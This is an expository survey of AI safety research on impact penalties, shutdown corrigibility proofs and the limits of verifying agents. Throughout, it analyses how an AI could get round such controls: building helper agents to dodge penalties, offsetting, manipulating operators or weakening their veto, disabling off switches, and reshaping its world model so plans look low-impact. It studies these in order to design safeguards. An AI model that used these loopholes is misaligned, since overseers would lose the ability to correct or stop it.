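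The room leaves the AI some incentive to resist being stopped. If the operator opens the door early, the AI gets no reward for the rest of the episode, so it has a reason to keep the operator inside. It could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter reply that the AI can affect the outside only through the operator, who can prevent it from carrying out any threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

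The design rules out any task in which the AI must act on the world directly or watch the results. The AI could write instructions for making two strawberries but couldn't make them itself. The operator would have to reward those instructions before anyone had tried them, so the AI would learn to write instructions that look convincing, and they would be correct only as far as the operator could tell. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter suggest using later episodes to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal, so that the operator gradually becomes a better judge. People would still have to decide whether to carry out a plan whose distant effects the AI had no reason to consider.

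## Formal measures of side effects

Unlike Mickey's flood penalty, an impact penalty discourages change in general. The more the AI changes the world, the more designers subtract from its reward, so they don't need to list everything it should leave alone. Researchers have written several such penalties as formulas, which makes it easier to see how each one can fail.

### Reward minus a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

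U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R is the impact penalty, and μ is the weight on that penalty. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can approach fairly easily, while R has no limit.

Suppose a careful plan makes 1,000 paperclips with an impact of 10, and a plan to take over the Earth's industry makes 10^20 with an impact of 1 million. If every paperclip is worth a point, the takeover scores worse than doing nothing only when the penalty's weight, μ, is above 10^14. But the careful plan does so whenever μ is above 100, so no weight makes the AI choose it. If the score is instead capped at 1 point, earned by making 1,000 paperclips, the AI chooses the careful plan at any weight between 0 and 0.1. An impact penalty therefore works much better with a bounded task.

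Even then, a suitable weight may not exist. Suppose a careful plan for copying a strawberry has a 90% chance of success and an impact of 10. A reckless plan is certain to succeed, and a flaw in the formula gives it an impact of only 11. At a high weight, the AI does nothing. As its designers lower the weight, the AI switches to the reckless plan at about 0.091 and never chooses the careful one. If the formula had given the reckless plan an impact of 1,000, the AI would have chosen the careful plan at any weight between about 0.0001 and 0.09.

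Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers who lower the weight gradually might go through a million settings at which the AI does nothing, and then skip the useful range. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the designers might not notice they have skipped it, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

### Measuring change

Counting displaced matter is a poor way to measure impact. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will therefore greatly alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would displace far less mass, so it would count as a trivial change by comparison.

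Armstrong and Levinstein propose a measure called "twenty billion questions", which describes the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. Although few people care how bright the South Pole is, an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities.

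Comparing probabilities also keeps chance consequences from counting as large effects. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and therefore votes for Alice, deciding the election. Nobody could have predicted this, so beforehand, the AI's presence barely changed Alice's probability of winning.

Later measures are based on what the agent could still do. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability of one state from another as the highest average of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it needs. At γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0.

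The simplest penalty would be 1 minus the reachability of the original state. But every irreversible action would then receive the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken an egg for an omelette would lose nothing more by setting fire to the kitchen. Relative reachability instead takes an average over all states:

penalty = average over states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0)

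For example, a room with three vases, each either intact or broken, has eight possible states. If time doesn't matter (γ = 1), an agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach four of them, so its penalty is 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty rises with the damage, but breaking the first vase adds more to it than breaking the other two together.

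Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could earn for goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best to achieve that goal. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

penalty(s, a) = sum over goals of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

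scale(s) = sum over goals of Q_i(s, ∅)

new reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The agent doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals. It only calculates how much an action would change its ability to achieve them.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room and a vase stands on the shortest path. The auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase and to switch on a lamp at the far end. Treating each route as a single action, the values might be:

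| Action | Flowers | Lamp | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.505 |
| Walk round the vase | 9.9 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

If the task reward is 1 for the short route and 0.95 for the long one, then at λ = 0.67 the robot gets about 0.66 for breaking the vase and 0.94 for walking round it. It breaks the vase only if λ is below about 0.1.

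The answer depends on which goals are chosen. If there were 30 goals and the other 29 were all like the lamp, the scaled penalty for breaking the vase would fall to 0.043, and λ would have to be above about 1.5 to protect it. Turner and colleagues generate their auxiliary goals at random. Each goal scores every possible state, so breaking a vase tends to affect many of the goals, and in their small test worlds five goals were enough.

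Relative reachability penalizes only lost abilities, while AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that hides from people who are about to shut it down gains the ability to achieve all its auxiliary goals. The penalty that discourages the agent from breaking vases therefore also gives it some reason not to disable its off switch. This deterrent is weak if the agent looks only one step ahead. In one of their examples, disabling the switch then incurs a penalty of 1 instead of 250 (at γ = 0.996), because an agent that did nothing now could still disable it at the next step. They therefore also compare what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps, which they call a rollout.

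*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains the purpose of such penalties with a game in which a person tells the AI its real objective only later, so the AI should keep its options open until then. Turner acknowledges that he has no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a similar idea. They assume that the agent will get another, unknown task in the same world, and give it a bonus for being able to do that task. Each possible future task is to reach some randomly chosen state. A simple bonus of this kind would give the agent a reason to take food away from someone who is eating, since a later task might involve the food. They therefore imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state, and count a task as done only once both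 agents have reached the goal:

value of a future task = average of γ^max(N, N′)

N is the number of steps the real agent needs, and N′ is the number the imaginary agent needs. At γ = 0.9, a task that takes the real agent five steps and the imaginary agent three is worth 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If the real agent needed only two steps, the task would be worth 0.9^3, or about 0.73, the same as if it needed three. If the food is gone in the imaginary agent's world, tasks that need it are worth nothing to either agent, so the real agent has no reason to take the food.

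Krakovna and colleagues define interference as departing from the baseline for any purpose except the current task. They prove that in a world without chance events, their bonus gives the agent no incentive to interfere. In such a world, the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Compared with what?

Each of these measures needs a baseline, and the usual choices fail in different ways. Suppose an AI earns 10 points for curing a cancer patient who would otherwise die in a month, and loses one point for each day the world differs noticeably from the baseline.

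The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the AI started. This baseline gives the AI a reason to prevent changes that people make, such as discharging patients from the next ward. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where an agent takes a dish off the belt so that a customer can't eat it.

Using the world as it would be if the AI had never acted as the baseline removes the penalty for discharging the other patients, since they would have been discharged anyway, but it gives the AI a reason to kill the cancer patient. In that world she dies after a month, so from then on the AI loses a point for every day she stays alive. Since it has already collected its 10 points, it gains by killing her. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back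 so that it breaks.

Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Under this stepwise baseline, the AI is penalized for the cure only once. After that, the patient stays alive if the AI does nothing, so killing her would count as a new impact.

The stepwise baseline handles delayed effects badly. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, a broken vase is already the default by the time it lands, so the agent isn't penalized for breaking it. Rollouts can fix this by predicting the fall when the agent lets go, but they don't encourage the agent to prevent harm it has set in motion. Suppose the cancer drug will destroy the patient's kidneys unless the AI gives her an antidote the next day. The AI is penalized for the kidney damage when it gives the drug, whether or not it plans to give the antidote. The next day kidney failure is the default, so the antidote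 counts as a further impact. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of a car that has accelerated towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. The stepwise penalty gives the car no reason to brake and would probably discourage it from braking.

She would again compare outcomes with a world in which the AI never acted, but would make the task reward continue for as long as the result lasts. If the AI earned 2 points for each day the patient lived, it would not kill the patient to avoid a 1-point penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore other harms. They add that an AI that keeps earning rewards after finishing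 its task has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. This is a serious drawback in an AI that should do one job and stop.

Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. A car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The operators of a single task could define a safe default for each stage, much as they could choose safe stopping points.

### Helpers that the penalty misses

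Turner's essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a dilemma about which effects to penalize. If designers penalize an agent for everything that happens, it will try to stop other people from changing things. If they exempt what others do, it will get others to cause side effects on its behalf. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows how an agent could build an accomplice.

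His agent lives on a grid and earns a reward when a robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red button. The agent builds a second robot and programs it to wait two turns and then act without restrictions. While the agent is building, its own shortest route to the red button stays the same, so it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing for the rest of the episode, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline, whatever the second robot does.

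Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline closes part of this loophole, because the penalty still applies after the helper starts work. But AUP and relative reachability measure only what the original agent could do. Armstrong finds that a helper can let the agent avoid most penalties for gaining abilities, but not penalties for losing them. He compares this to a rule that limits how much cash he carries, which he could satisfy by spending the cash while keeping a bank card. With this baseline, relative reachability is therefore more effective than AUP, which was supposed to limit the agent's power. Twenty billion questions also remains effective, because it measures changes in the world whoever makes them.

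Banning the agent from building robots would not be enough. Armstrong notes that the helper could be a boulder the agent sets rolling, or that the agent could restrict itself, for example by disabling its ability to turn so that walking past the red button doesn't make the button easier to reach. Naiff and Goel add that the agent could persuade a person to help. One commenter on Armstrong's post asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age and many other things, and the commenter doubted that a short formula could capture it.

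Armstrong worked out these tricks by hand for very small worlds. If there were many auxiliary goals, a helper would have to satisfy many constraints at once. He expects a capable agent to manage this, and an AI that can copy a strawberry cell by cell could presumably build good helpers.

Operators can create the problem by accident, because a backup for an important job would seem like a sensible precaution. Arbital's *Low impact* describes two AIs, each ready to take over the whole task if the other fails. Each calculates that if it did nothing, the other would do almost the same work, so it judges its own impact to be close to zero.

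### When the AI's picture of the world changes

The formulas assume a fixed set of states, but a capable AI learns its own description of the world and may revise it. Suppose the penalty measures how far atoms move. If the AI later describes matter only in terms of quarks, it may find no atoms to measure, and the penalty drops to zero.

A penalty on the number of things an action affects could stop working as the AI learns more. An early version of the AI sees only a few effects of each action. A later version knows that even moving a finger exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything within reach of its influence, so every action receives the maximum penalty and the penalty no longer affects the AI's choices. Arbital raises the concern that this might not happen until the AI is too intelligent for anyone to shut down. Tests on earlier versions would have shown the penalty working.

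Weather poses a similar problem. If everything the AI does will eventually change the weather, the penalty may not discourage it from deliberately steering a hurricane. Armstrong and Levinstein's method would count the steered hurricane as an impact because the AI can predict it. One question raised on Arbital is whether such a rule would also allow an AI to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Lindner and colleagues note, on the other hand, that the better an AI predicts the detailed consequences of ordinary actions, the more of those actions look like large impacts and the more reason it has to do nothing.

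Naiff and Goel warn that an AI might also change its own model of the world so that its plans appear to have little impact. It would have more incentive to do this than to tamper with its reward, because a weaker penalty would help it achieve things in the real world. They found little research on this problem or on changing world models in general. Among other things, they suggest letting the AI learn about the world first and then training a separate classifier to recognize impact, without changing what the AI has learned. For a single task, the AI's developers could try to keep the world model fixed until the task is done. This is harder if the task requires the AI to make new discoveries in biology.

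### How much must the AI know about people?

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether designers could specify "few side effects" without teaching an AI what people care about. Arbital expresses the hope that they can, because the idea of having few effects may be simple enough for an AI to learn with a manageable amount of training. The success of random auxiliary goals in small test worlds offers some support for this hope.

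Lindner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen, so the AI prefers the toxic one. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the AI shuts the plant down if the weight is high and still prefers the toxic reaction if it is lower. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so required no resources.

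Measures based on options may do somewhat better. In the comments on Krakovna's post about baselines, Armstrong argued that a penalty needs to treat a dead pedestrian differently from a pigeon that has flown away. Krakovna replied that it already would, because killing a pedestrian removes more options. Another commenter asked how this would decide between running over one human, several pigeons or several cats. Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably can't avoid using some human meaning, though an AI might learn it by observing the world.

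In the same discussion, Turner said he thought that preventing an AI from seizing power should not require knowledge of what people value, but that weighing pigeons against cats would. He also admitted that AUP would miss a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, because this hardly changes what the agent can do. AUP would also miss the deaths of people the AI has no use for. Relative reachability would count those deaths if its list of states included them, but someone has to decide which states to list.

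Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on what people care about, but argue that impact is easier to learn than human values. They say that Gandhi and Hitler would have disagreed about whether invading Poland was good, but would have agreed that its impact was large. Designers could therefore ask many people to estimate an impact and use the highest estimate. The AI could also overestimate impact without doing harm, and it would need accurate estimates only for low-impact plans.

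This is a good argument that an AI does not need a full description of human values. But Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, requires a measure to catch every change a person might care about without raising so many false alarms that no plan passes. Using the highest estimate makes it easier to catch every such change but harder to avoid false alarms. Yudkowsky's genie would therefore need to know roughly what matters to people, though it might not need to predict their decisions, which Christiano's AI must do.

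### When the task itself is a large change

A pivotal act is supposed to change the world a great deal, and even an ordinary task can have large effects that its operators want. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that builds its operator a house and then, to limit its impact, keeps the operator out, because living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy. For the same reason, an AI carrying out a pivotal act might choose the version least likely to work, or restore the original danger afterwards.

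Taylor and colleagues, and later Lindner and colleagues, suggest exempting any effects caused by achieving the goal. This would allow the operator to live in the house, but it would also exempt the house's collapse if the AI had designed it badly. Arbital gives the example of an AI that paints every car pink using tiny machines that keep copying themselves. The machines' spread and people's surprise at the pink cars follow equally from the painting, and the obvious difference is that people would mind the spread much more.

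Arbital considers a measure that exempts only the consequences shared by most ways of doing the task. If the task is to paint cars pink, the measure would exempt people noticing, which almost any method causes, but not filling the world with machines, which few methods do. But if shutting down a nuclear plant typically releases some radioactivity, the measure would exempt that release too, even though the AI should try to prevent it. And nobody knows the typical consequences of copying a strawberry cell by cell, because nobody has ever done it.

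Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to get a large benefit from an AI that otherwise has little impact. In one example, the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and the penalty measures how much the world in which its pick does best differs from a world in which a random pick does best. The AI may therefore make success more likely, but it has to leave the rest of the world much as a lucky guess would have. This works because a random pick succeeds one time in 1,000, so a world with a lucky guess is fairly normal. A world in which people copied a strawberry by luck would be too unusual to be a good standard for safety. Quantilizers have a similar weakness when success is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

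Their other method divides a task between two AIs. In their example, the AIs must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each is designed to consider only what happens if the other is switched off. In that case it expects the laser to miss, so it can give the correct number without expecting any large effect. Since both are actually running, the laser hits the asteroid. But neither AI can be allowed to learn that the other is running, which rules out robots that move around and observe the results of their work. The method suits a task that ends in a few numbers much better than one that requires months in a laboratory.

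Arbital suggests a more modest use for an impact measure: ranking a plan's effects by size and showing the largest to the operators. They approve the effects they want, and the AI keeps the rest small. The measure would have to catch every large effect, but it would no longer have to separate good effects from bad ones. This suits a single task, because the operators would have to approve only one plan. However, an AI that gets a better score for every effect its operators approve has a reason to influence their answers.

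## Proofs about having the properties together

A safeguard that works alone may fail when combined with another, so an AI for one high-stakes task needs properties that can hold at the same time. Soares and colleagues found no single utility function that met their five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button, but they didn't prove that none exists. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proves that no single reward meets all five requirements across a certain class of environments. He then designs an agent with five separate goals, intended to meet them.

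### Why a single reward fails

Nayebi's environments have three special features. Shutting down gives the agent a reward of 0 from then on. The agent can rewire itself, which permanently replaces its reward with a constant more than twice as high as any reward it could get without rewiring. In some catastrophic states, the agent still gets a positive reward.

Suppose honest work earns at most 1 point per step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is at most 10. Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent avoids it whenever it expects to earn anything by continuing. Rewiring itself to get 2.1 points per step is worth 21, so the agent does so if it can. If it can't, and it can reach some rich resource only through a catastrophe, it accepts the catastrophe.

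Each failure follows almost directly from one of the three features. The theorem rules out a reward that is safe in every environment of this kind, but the builders of an AI for one task need a reward that is safe in one laboratory. Nayebi's agent avoids the problem because it earns points for waiting, and because the game he analyzes has no action that rewards the agent for rewiring itself. Having several goals does not explain the agent's success, since it adds its five scores into one number.

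### Five goals with safety first

The game is a one-round version of the off-switch game in which the AI and the human may each know things the other doesn't. The AI can act immediately, which also disables the off switch. It can switch itself off, or it can propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off. It can also send her a message. Its total score is a weighted sum of five scores:

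| Goal | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting immediately or switching itself off | 34 |
| Keeping the switch usable | 0, minus any change in the chance that the switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | 0, minus the average change in a set of auxiliary quantities | 21 |
| Task | Between −B and B | 1 |

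The low-impact score adapts attainable utility preservation to an AI that is unsure what state the world is in. The weights must decrease from top to bottom and meet three conditions, where m is the smallest impact above zero that the measure can record:

deference weight > truth weight + ½ × impact weight + B × task weight

truth weight > ½ × impact weight + B × task weight

impact weight > (2B/m) × task weight

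With B = 1, m = 0.1 and a task weight of 1, the impact weight must exceed 20, so 21 is enough. The truth weight must exceed both 11.5 and the impact weight, so it can be 22. The switch weight can then be 23, and the deference weight must exceed 22 + 10.5 + 1 = 33.5, so it can be 34. With these weights, an AI that waits scores at least 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at the task. An AI that acts immediately scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11.

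If the measure can record an impact as small as 0.001, the impact weight must exceed 2,000 and the deference weight must exceed 3,000. In the workshop version of the paper (February 2026), Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to a coarser scale or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up to 0.1 makes an impact weight of 21 sufficient again, but it penalizes an impact of 0.001 as if it were a hundred times larger. Using a threshold leaves any number of small effects unpenalized.

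Nayebi proves that under these conditions, an AI following any optimal policy waits, keeps the switch usable, does not lie and has no recorded impact. Among the policies that meet all four requirements, the AI picks one that does best at the task.

### How much of this is proved

The theorem mostly assumes deference, since the AI waits because waiting earns the most heavily weighted reward. The weight on the switch doesn't appear in any of the three conditions because waiting never disables the switch in this game. Nayebi proves how large the weights must be to prevent the other goals from overriding deference. His result holds whatever the human knows and however irrational she is, whereas the AI in the original off-switch game stops deferring to a human who makes too many mistakes.

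Designers would still have to define what counts as waiting when an AI runs a laboratory, because the AI could formally ask for permission after making refusal disastrous. The deference goal also penalizes the AI for switching itself off, so after finishing its job it would keep waiting until somebody stopped it.

The condition on the impact weight is a bigger obstacle to useful work. An impact of 0.1 lowers the AI's score by 2.1 points, while complete success at the task scores only 2 points more than complete failure. The AI therefore scores higher by failing than by having any recorded impact. Nayebi's proof assumes that the AI always has an option with no impact. But if the human approves a plan that changes one of the auxiliary quantities, the impact is no longer zero, so the AI scores higher by choosing a true statement that will lead her to refuse. Nayebi doesn't specify which auxiliary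 quantities to use. The AI will hardly do anything if they cover most of what people care about, but it can flood the workshop without penalty if they cover only the off switch and the power supply.

### Errors, long tasks and successors

Real systems would learn these goals imperfectly. Nayebi counts it as a failure if the AI doesn't wait, tells a lie or has a recorded impact, and proves that

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

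Each Δ is the smallest number of points the AI can lose through one kind of failure. With the example weights, it loses at least 1 point for not waiting, 21 for lying and 0.1 for a recorded impact, so the first factor is about 11. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the total error must be below 0.0009 points, on a score that can vary by more than 100. Larger gaps between the weights have limited benefit, because they also magnify errors in the goals. With weights of 2,000, 1,002, 1,001, 1,000 and 1, an AI that planned perfectly would still have to learn every goal to within about 0.00004.

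Nayebi's abstract describes the model error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error across all possible situations. Tests can show that the average error is small, but they can't rule out a large error in new situations, and a pivotal act would create many of them. Planning error is how far the AI's behavior falls short of the best possible under the true goals. By assuming this error is small, the theorem assumes that the AI already behaves almost exactly as its designers intended.

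The version for many steps is much weaker. The AI must get approval for each action, so the operators of a long task would have to answer thousands of requests. Each Δ must also exceed the most the AI could gain later by misbehaving now. With the example weights and γ = 0.9, that is 1,818 points, compared with Δs of 1, 21 and 0.1. Nayebi says designers can meet this requirement by raising the weights if γ is small enough. His formula puts the limit on γ at about 0.048 when the smallest impact is 0.1. The real limit is about 0.011, because raising the impact weight also requires raising the three weights above it, and the weights always total more than 4.5 times the impact weight. An AI with a γ that low would value a reward one step away at about 1% of an immediate one, so it could hardly plan a laboratory project. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but he doesn't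 work out how.

Two other guarantees establish very little. Nayebi's model includes a meter that runs from 0 to 1 as the operators lose control. Even if the AI never fails in any of the three ways over ten rounds, his bound allows a 96% chance that the meter passes 0.9. He also proves that people benefit overall from a many-step agent if its errors are small enough, but the proof requires every safe step to be worth at least B on average. No step can be worth more than B, so the proof applies only when every safe step is worth exactly B and the AI makes no errors.

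Nayebi simply stipulates that any agent the AI creates inherits the same five goals. The workshop version also penalizes the AI for changing its own goals or getting people to change them. That penalty could discourage it from telling its operators about a flaw in those goals. The 2025 version called the framework implementable on existing language models, but the workshop version says it is not a "turn-key solution" for them.

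### Strict priority, and rewards for actions

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains why giving obedience a finite weight is fragile. A bonus of 3 points for obeying a shutdown command outweighs one task whose best and worst results differ by 2 points, but not two such tasks. The bonus must therefore grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option equally good, so the AI couldn't tell good work from bad. The paper instead has the AI compare its options by obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. Operators of a single bounded task need this less, since they can limit what the task is worth.

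Strict priority can also prevent useful work. If "do not kill" always takes precedence over fetching coffee, a robot may refuse to drive to the shop, because any drive carries some risk of killing someone. According to the paper, shutdown is easier because the command is clear and people can prepare a safe state in advance. But an AI that gave strict priority to the probability of a successful shutdown would have the broom's problem, and would keep trying to raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99% without ever starting the task. Nayebi's agent avoids this because its deference score depends on its own move, which it can be certain of, and not on the result.

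Hudson (2025) proves a more general result of this kind in *Corrigibility Transformation*. Hudson calls a goal interruptible if the possibility that someone will interrupt an action never changes which actions are best. The result is that, for agents with a rich enough choice of actions, a goal can be interruptible only if it rewards the choice of action itself, before any consequences follow.

Hudson also shows how to modify almost any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts corrections. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for going straight to a target and refusing any request to shut down. If it first takes a detour to press a button that blocks such requests, it gets 9 points. If it goes straight there but accepts requests, it has a 50% chance of shutdown and expects 5 points. An AI that isn't allowed to refuse will therefore press the button. Hudson's version scores each route as if the AI could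 refuse without penalty, then adds a small bonus, say 0.1, for actually accepting requests. The direct route with acceptance now scores 10.1 and the detour 9.1. Since the AI gets the bonus whether or not anyone asks it to stop, it gains nothing by provoking a request.

Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance before a request arrives, provided that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself and that outcomes depend on the AI's actions and not on its inner goals. An extension covers successors, but it needs a list of the actions that would create disobedient ones. The AI must also lose at least a little by blocking requests, because the new goal gives it no reason to avoid blocking them when it loses nothing by doing so. Hudson treats side effects as a separate problem, so an AI with this goal would stop when told to but could cause damage before then.

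### When obedience also benefits people

An AI can obey its operators and still leave them worse off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions that together guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average:

- Obedience: the AI and any helpers it has created shut down whenever the human asks.
- Vigilance: the human asks whenever, given what she knows, she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
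- Caution: stopping the AI leaves her, on average, no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

Suppose three situations are equally likely, and letting the AI continue is worth 6, −3 or −12, while stopping it is worth 0. If the AI always continues, the average is −3. If the human is vigilant and the AI is obedient, it stops in the two bad cases and the average is 2. The general proof works the same way. The human always gets at least as much as she would expect from stopping the AI, and caution ensures stopping is worth at least 0 on average.

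Caution is needed because the AI could otherwise make itself indispensable, for instance by taking over a hospital's power supply. If stopping it were then worth −20 in all three situations, a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it, and the average would fall back to −3. A pivotal act may violate caution even if the AI isn't scheming, because leaving one half-finished could be worse than never starting it.

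Vigilance and caution both depend on what the human really values. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who could write those values down could simply have the AI maximize them. Their conditions also permit some manipulation. For example, an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as people still gained overall.

Carey and Everitt also consider AIs that work out for themselves when to shut down, such as a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The chatbot may end up doing what the user wants, but it fails a user who wants to be obeyed. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it leaves people at least as well off as shutdown would, even after any change of mind that doesn't itself make them less vigilant.

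Nayebi proves that being correctable doesn't guarantee being beneficial, or the reverse. In one example, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything. The AI waits, tells the truth, gets permission and does harm. In the other, acting has a small positive value and shutting down is worth 0. The AI disables its off switch and acts, which benefits the human even though she has lost control. In the one-round game, Nayebi's five-goal agent guarantees a benefit, but only if the human is vigilant and shutdown is safe. That proof relies on Carey and Everitt's result.

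Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even an AI with a correct goal of human welfare has a reason to weaken its operators' veto. Such an AI would not harm humanity at large, but the veto holders are a tiny share of humanity. If ten operators oversee an AI that serves eight billion people, their welfare is about one 800-millionth of the total, so manipulating them may barely reduce the welfare the AI is trying to promote. Clark assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally, that the harm stays with the operators, and that the AI sees no value in having them correct its mistakes. The last assumption matters most, because an AI that expects to make mistakes has a reason to leave its operators able to correct them.

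### Checking an agent before it runs

Operators might accept weaker guarantees about an AI's goals if they could check its behavior in advance. But Nayebi proves that no program can tell, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. His proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually finish. Nayebi imagines an agent that runs an arbitrary program and causes a catastrophe if the program finishes. A program that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also solve the halting problem.

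Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extend this to language models that use tools. A list of approved tools doesn't help if it includes an interpreter, because the model can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data. For any method of predicting whether agents are safe, they construct an agent that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

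The builders of a single AI don't need a method that works for every possible agent. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI only from operations with proven properties and making sure that it always halts. A second program would judge each output and replace any bad one with a harmless substitute. The difficulty is then in getting the second program to recognize a bad output. An AI that halts may also have started something in the world that continues after it stops.

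Limiting the number of steps makes checking easier. Nayebi argues that a checker can test an agent efficiently over a short, fixed run. His proof doesn't quite show this, because the checker passes any agent that appears to misbehave in less than a quarter of simulated runs, so an agent that misbehaves in 1% of them would pass. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure. The simulator would also have to match the real world, and nobody has one that does this for biology the AI hasn't invented yet.

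Franco and Gershenson limit the agent's memory and how long each tool can run, but not the number of rounds. They prove that checking such an agent is possible in principle but PSPACE-complete, so all known methods can take exponentially long. An agent that remembers only its last ten results, each with 1,000 possible values, can be in 10^30 situations. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly concludes that no checker can be infallible, complete and fast. A strict limit on the number of steps in a task avoids part of this problem. But Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so operators who give each stage of a task to a separate AI would have to check the whole group.

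### The properties in pairs

None of these joint results includes limited optimization. Nayebi caps the task reward, but his agent still maximizes it. Few theorems cover how the properties affect one another, so most comparisons between them rest on informal reasoning.

Low impact partly supports shutdown, because attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for disabling its off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest, but don't prove, that impact penalties could also help with caution, because people can more safely stop an AI whose effects are small or reversible.

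The same formula can also give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a shutdown command works only if the agent cooperates, and an agent that ignores it could earn 10 points on each of two auxiliary goals. If the agent complies, it can no longer earn those points, so the formula gives it a penalty of 20, the largest possible loss. This holds only if doing nothing would leave the agent running.

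An agent may also resist an order to stop because stopping midway would have more impact than finishing. Suppose an AI has opened a dam's gates to repair them. Finishing the repair would have an impact of 2, while stopping now would flood a valley, with an impact of 30. An AI that cares only about the repair and its impact will keep going. Nayebi's inequalities resolve such conflicts in favor of deference. With the example weights, waiting instead of acting is worth 68 points and avoiding impact is worth at most 21, so the AI obeys and the valley floods. The weights determine who makes the decision, but the operators still have to make sure that stopping is safe.

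Limited optimization supports shutdown in one way that follows from a theorem. A quantilizer makes no action, including resisting shutdown, more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. If trusted people would resist one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 resists at most one time in 10,000. But an agent that settles for an adequate result might also settle for partial obedience. With Nayebi's example weights, a satisficer that accepts any total above 10 could wait for permission and lie, since that can score 34 − 22 + 1 = 13.

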